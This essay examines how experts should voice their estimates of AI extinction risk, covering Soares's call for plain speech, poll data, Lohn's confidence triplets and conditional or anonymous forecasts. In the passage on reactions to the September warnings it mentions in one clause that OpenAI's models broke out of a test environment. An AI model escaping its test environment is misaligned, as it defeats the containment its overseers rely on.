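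Soares distinguishes courage in content from arrogance in tone. He accepts that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys listeners and can cause a backlash. A speaker can name the danger she believes in and still tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree. Soares's examples of courageous wording include "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death". His cowardly examples include telling people to worry about AI even if they think disaster is very unlikely, when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. By this standard, someone who believes the risk is 5% and says so clearly is as courageous as someone who believes it is 90% and says so. Soares is asking for what Murphy called consistency between judgement and forecast.

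Soares's evidence is anecdotal. He can't share all the details of these dinners, and an official who accepts an invitation to one is probably more worried than most. He also reports the objection that officials may tell the other diners what they want to hear.

Nate Soares reports that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals before publishing their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the AI workers and elected officials they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. If that private praise was sincere, some politicians are also holding back their views.

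### What readers disputed

Many commenters on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* share Soares's concern about AI but doubt parts of his diagnosis. Soares suggested that experts who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% carry that uncertainty into meetings with officials, and forget that they all consider the situation reckless. One commenter, Buck, didn't know anyone who spoke to officials without conviction for this reason. He thought the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 were happy to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. Soares answered that phrases like theirs, such as "mitigate extreme risks", let a speaker treat the risk as tiny one day and large the next.

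Another commenter guessed that people express uncertainty mainly because they fear their real position is unpalatable, which would be strategic hedging. But one person who does express uncertainty gave a sincere reason for it. He wrote that, from the point of view of someone who puts the risk at 25%, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. He compared it to the Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah's regime had to end but had not thought enough about what would replace it. When someone replied that people like him often don't mention that they wish the race would stop, he agreed that he had sometimes left this out and said he would try to include it. He had apparently done so to avoid encouraging a policy he thought was bad, not to protect himself.

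Buck also objected to speakers treating their beliefs as obvious when the audience doesn't share them. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, or feel they aren't allowed to ask why. He had made this mistake himself in a talk, and a critic had written about it. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe.

Buck and Soares disagreed more about why officials had become receptive. Buck credited almost all of the change to better AI. Soares replied that the congressional staff he met in the summer of 2023 were already receptive, and that blunt people had been putting the arguments to officials ever since. AI improved over the same years that these people were making their case, so we can't tell from the change in mood which mattered more. Soares's friend makes a similar point about SB 1047, since a message that works in 2025 might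 have failed in 2023.

### What a blunt warning can cost

If a warning of extinction by a certain date is correct, nobody will survive to confirm it, so the public can only ever see such warnings fail. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If the true figure is 10%, there is a 90% chance that people will still be here in 2036, and his opponents will be able to call the warning a false alarm. Other warnings have earlier dates. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon told the BBC in September that the worst case was two years away, and described one scenario that would take six months to a year. If governments act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning will look like a false alarm too.

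NASA's ozone warning of 1992 shows how opponents use such cases. Stating a probability offers some protection, as it did in the road-salt experiment. But few people would remember the probability a decade later, and opponents would have no reason to mention it.

Blunt warnings can also make technical audiences trust a speaker less. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told *The Guardian* that Terminator scenarios are a large distraction from real issues, and the mathematician Klainerman called confident predictions of doom irresponsible. In Palmeira and Heath's experiments, people who were good at trick questions tended to distrust high confidence. One answer is that legislators and voters decide on laws, so their opinion matters more than that of sceptical engineers. But Soares himself advises people to point out that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers are worried,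 and that argument gets weaker if blunt warnings drive other researchers away.

The third cost is that a shared slogan can hide disagreement. People who put the risk at 25% and people who put it at 90% can both call the race to superintelligence reckless. For many decisions the difference doesn't matter. Both groups would want companies to report dangerous incidents, for example. But suppose a government is considering a ban that it would have to back with force, and the ban is worth its dangers only if the risk from AI is above 50%. The two groups should give opposite advice, and an official who has heard only that the race is reckless won't know that they disagree.

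### What the polls can test

Blunt warnings will fail, however sincere, if the public finds talk of extinction absurd. Polls give some evidence on this, but their questions differ so much that the wording matters as much as the numbers. YouGov first asked its question about the end of the human race in 2023, in a poll of 20,810 Americans. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) gives an Australian figure from the same month. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ended in early June 2026. After Coxon's resignation on 8 September, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO, and Quinnipiac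 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years" | 25% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
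| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First for POLITICO, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |

In the American polls since 2025, agreement rises as the claim gets weaker, from 27% for "likely" extinction to 73% for concern about a potential threat. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can still be very concerned about it, so the 73% doesn't mean that most Americans share Hubinger's estimate. News reports can also distort poll results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents to the POLITICO poll warned of "moderate risk", but 26% chose "moderate",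 20% said the risk was significant and 17% said destruction was almost certain.

The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov survey is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only 20% said "very likely", and the question offered no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to pick a side. A majority called each of the five predictions likely. At least 23% must have called it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intelligent for humans to control. This resembles Friedman's finding that officials tended to believe whatever a question proposed. Just before this, only 47% had said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so some of the 53% who then called AI's destruction of humanity likely probably meant a modest chance by "somewhat likely".

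SmarterArticles concludes that the warnings of September 2026 moved public opinion, but the October 2025 and September 2026 figures come from different poll questions. When Quinnipiac repeated a question, 55% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did in late September. The large rise came earlier, from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But this question is about daily life, so people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

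In YouGov's polling, concern about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found it rising again in 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers more than three years, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one warning. Still, a cautious campaigner could reasonably worry that the subject is becoming a partisan issue. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

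These polls support Soares on one point, because many people don't find the idea of extinction by AI ridiculous. They give less support to the hope that stating the danger plainly will make people act. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest so far about AI safety. Soares could reply that voters give AI a low priority because experts have talked about it so mildly. The polls are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people rarely organise their lives around a danger they can't see.

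People also don't trust every messenger. In the POLITICO poll, about half believed that the AI leaders issuing warnings were sincere. In Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. Campaigners might therefore do better to describe the danger bluntly and ask for something moderate.

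Industry and political leaders had quick but mixed reactions to September's warnings. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. But President Trump soon called the fear of extinction a hoax. We can't credit the blunt wording with all of this, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that July, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon spoke.

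Only an experiment that changes nothing but the wording could settle how much wording matters. Researchers could show each participant one of three statements from the same expert: that AI will probably kill everyone, that she puts the chance at 25% for stated reasons, or that nobody can rule it out. They would then measure trust, the participants' own estimates and their support for a particular law. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two statements, they would need roughly 1,600 people per statement. They should also question the same people a year later, when no catastrophe has happened, because the case for caution is mostly about what people will think then. The study of the Harvard audience can't settle the question because it followed people through a single event. The experiments on financial advisers and unemployment figures suggest that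 a number would reduce trust in the expert less than vague doubt would, but none of them tested a claim as strange as the end of the world.

### A number with its reasons

Speakers can mostly avoid choosing between bluntness and hedging. Someone who says "I think there is a 25% chance that AI will kill us all, and this is why" states the danger plainly while admitting her doubt.

Giving a number makes it harder for an expert to be vague for safety, because she can't later claim to have meant something else. Giving reasons reduces the pressure to stay close to the consensus. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert moves her forecast toward the consensus because the audience can judge her only by comparing the forecast with the outcome. If listeners can examine her argument, an unusual number is less likely to look like incompetence. The evidence for giving numbers is fairly good, since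 the volcanologist who said "20% likelihood" lost less credibility than the one who said "unlikely". The benefit of adding reasons is mostly theoretical, though Hansen's forecast of five metres of sea level rise shows how it can help, because any reader could see that it depended on a ten-year doubling and decide whether to believe that.

People may still dismiss a warning that includes a number. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that people constantly hear that they should care about some tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and learn to ignore such claims. A speaker who means 10% should therefore make clear that this isn't a tiny chance, perhaps by adding that nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing.

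### Confidence triplets

People with thin evidence for a frightening number may lower the number instead of reporting it and saying that the evidence is thin. Stating likelihood separately from confidence removes this reason to lower it. The climate panel did this when it published its frightening upper figure for sea level rise and marked the evidence as weak.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes replacing the single probability of an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I] (*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, 2026). C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it won't, and I is her ignorance.

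Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, of which one has a star and two are blank. You know that one face in six has a star, so C is 1/6. You know that two have none, so N is 2/6, and the three unseen faces make I equal to 3/6. Your "Belief" in rolling a star is C, or about 17%. Its "Plausibility" is whatever the evidence against it leaves open, 1 − N, or about 67%. If you have to give one probability, Lohn uses

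*p* = C / (C + N),

which here is 1/3. This amounts to assuming that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen.

Two experts could both say that the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The first, with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], thinks she knows everything relevant and the rest is luck. The second, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. More research could greatly change the second expert's estimate but not the first's, and a minister who hears only "25%" can't tell which kind of estimate it is. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is telling us only that N is less than 1.

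The triplets also matter when someone combines experts' estimates. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance for both, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. One standard method, Dempster's rule, drops the contradictory part and rescales, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. A simple average would give 17.5% in both cases, because it ignores whether the experts' remaining doubt is ignorance or disbelief.

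The method has serious weaknesses. Dempster's rule needs independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. Lohn suggests another rule for that case. The formula for *p* also breaks down when an expert has no evidence against catastrophe. Someone with [0.25, 0, 0.75] has modest evidence for it and admits great ignorance, yet the formula gives her a *p* of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that putting numbers on the unknown is still hard. He recommends triplets mainly for clearer communication, not for accuracy, and had not yet seen anyone use them for AI risk.

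They would also give a nervous expert a new way to overstate her uncertainty. Ignorance doesn't appear in the formula for *p*, so a Brier score based on *p* would not penalise her for claiming far more ignorance than she has. That makes the simpler half of the proposal more attractive. CSET suggests that policymakers keep asking how likely a disaster is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. An expert can answer in words, and the extra questions make it harder to answer everything with "we don't know".

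### One's own view and the average of experts

Another remedy is for experts to routinely give two estimates, as Hinton did, one based on their own analysis and one adjusted for their colleagues' opinions. They would have less incentive to shift their stated views toward the consensus because they could be both candid and modest. Anyone averaging estimates across the field could use the unadjusted ones to avoid counting the consensus twice.

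The support for this comes mainly from arithmetic, along with the climate panel's advice that team members write down their individual judgements before they talk. But the economists in the Philadelphia survey gave their private information too much weight, so an expert's own view may well be less accurate than her blended one. Journalists will also be tempted to quote the more dramatic number, so each number needs a label that will be quoted with it, as in "my own analysis gives 50%, but I would bet on 15%".

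### Forecasts with conditions

Some experts sound calm because they expect people to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is 80% if companies keep racing and 5% if governments slow them down. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will do so. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5%, or 20%. That number is honest, but a legislator needs to know that she thinks slowing the companies would cut the risk from 80% to 5%. Soares similarly says that someone who is hopeful because she expects humanity to change course should still say where the present course leads.

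Conditional forecasts make experts less afraid of being wrong about things outside their expertise, such as politics or the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could give separate figures for slow and rapid progress without agreeing on which was coming. Institutions can also use conditional forecasts, as Adrian recommends central banks do.

The conditions must be precise, however. Future of Life Institute (2025), a poll from a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with that and still feel safe. Conditional forecasts also bring back a problem from the Brexit study. If a slowdown is likely, the 80% estimate for racing will probably never be tested, so forecasters have more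 room to exaggerate it.

### Anonymous answers next to signed ones

Anonymity makes experts less afraid of how employers or colleagues will react. It also removes the rewards for being alarming, since nobody gains followers or sells shares with an anonymous estimate. That could make such estimates more believable to an audience in which only about half think AI leaders mean their warnings.

An anonymous survey is most useful alongside signed answers to the same question. Suppose a random half of a panel signs its answers and gives a median of 5%, while the anonymous half gives 12%. By the football pundit's formula, the typical signer is acting as if a false alarm were about 2.6 times as bad as a missed danger. The comparison would give listeners a rough estimate of how much more the group is penalized for false alarms than for missed dangers, without exposing any individual.

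The evidence for anonymity is mixed. Anonymity made the Thomson Reuters stock analysts more accurate, but most forecasters in the European Central Bank's anonymous survey reused an existing forecast. Survey organisers would do better to ask a question that respondents haven't already answered in public.

### Published track records

A track record helps counter the habit of remembering only spectacular failures. If a researcher has warned of ten separate dangers, giving each a 10% chance, and one has happened, the result matches her forecasts, even though an opponent could list nine false alarms. A track record also penalizes exaggeration, which anonymity alone does not. Weather forecasters and volunteers in forecasting tournaments are well calibrated, which suggests that regular scoring helps.

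Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, but a researcher worried about it can make related forecasts that we can check sooner. If she thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, she can say what she expects AI systems to be doing by 2028 if she is right, how likely each of those things is, and how much she would lower her estimate if they don't happen.
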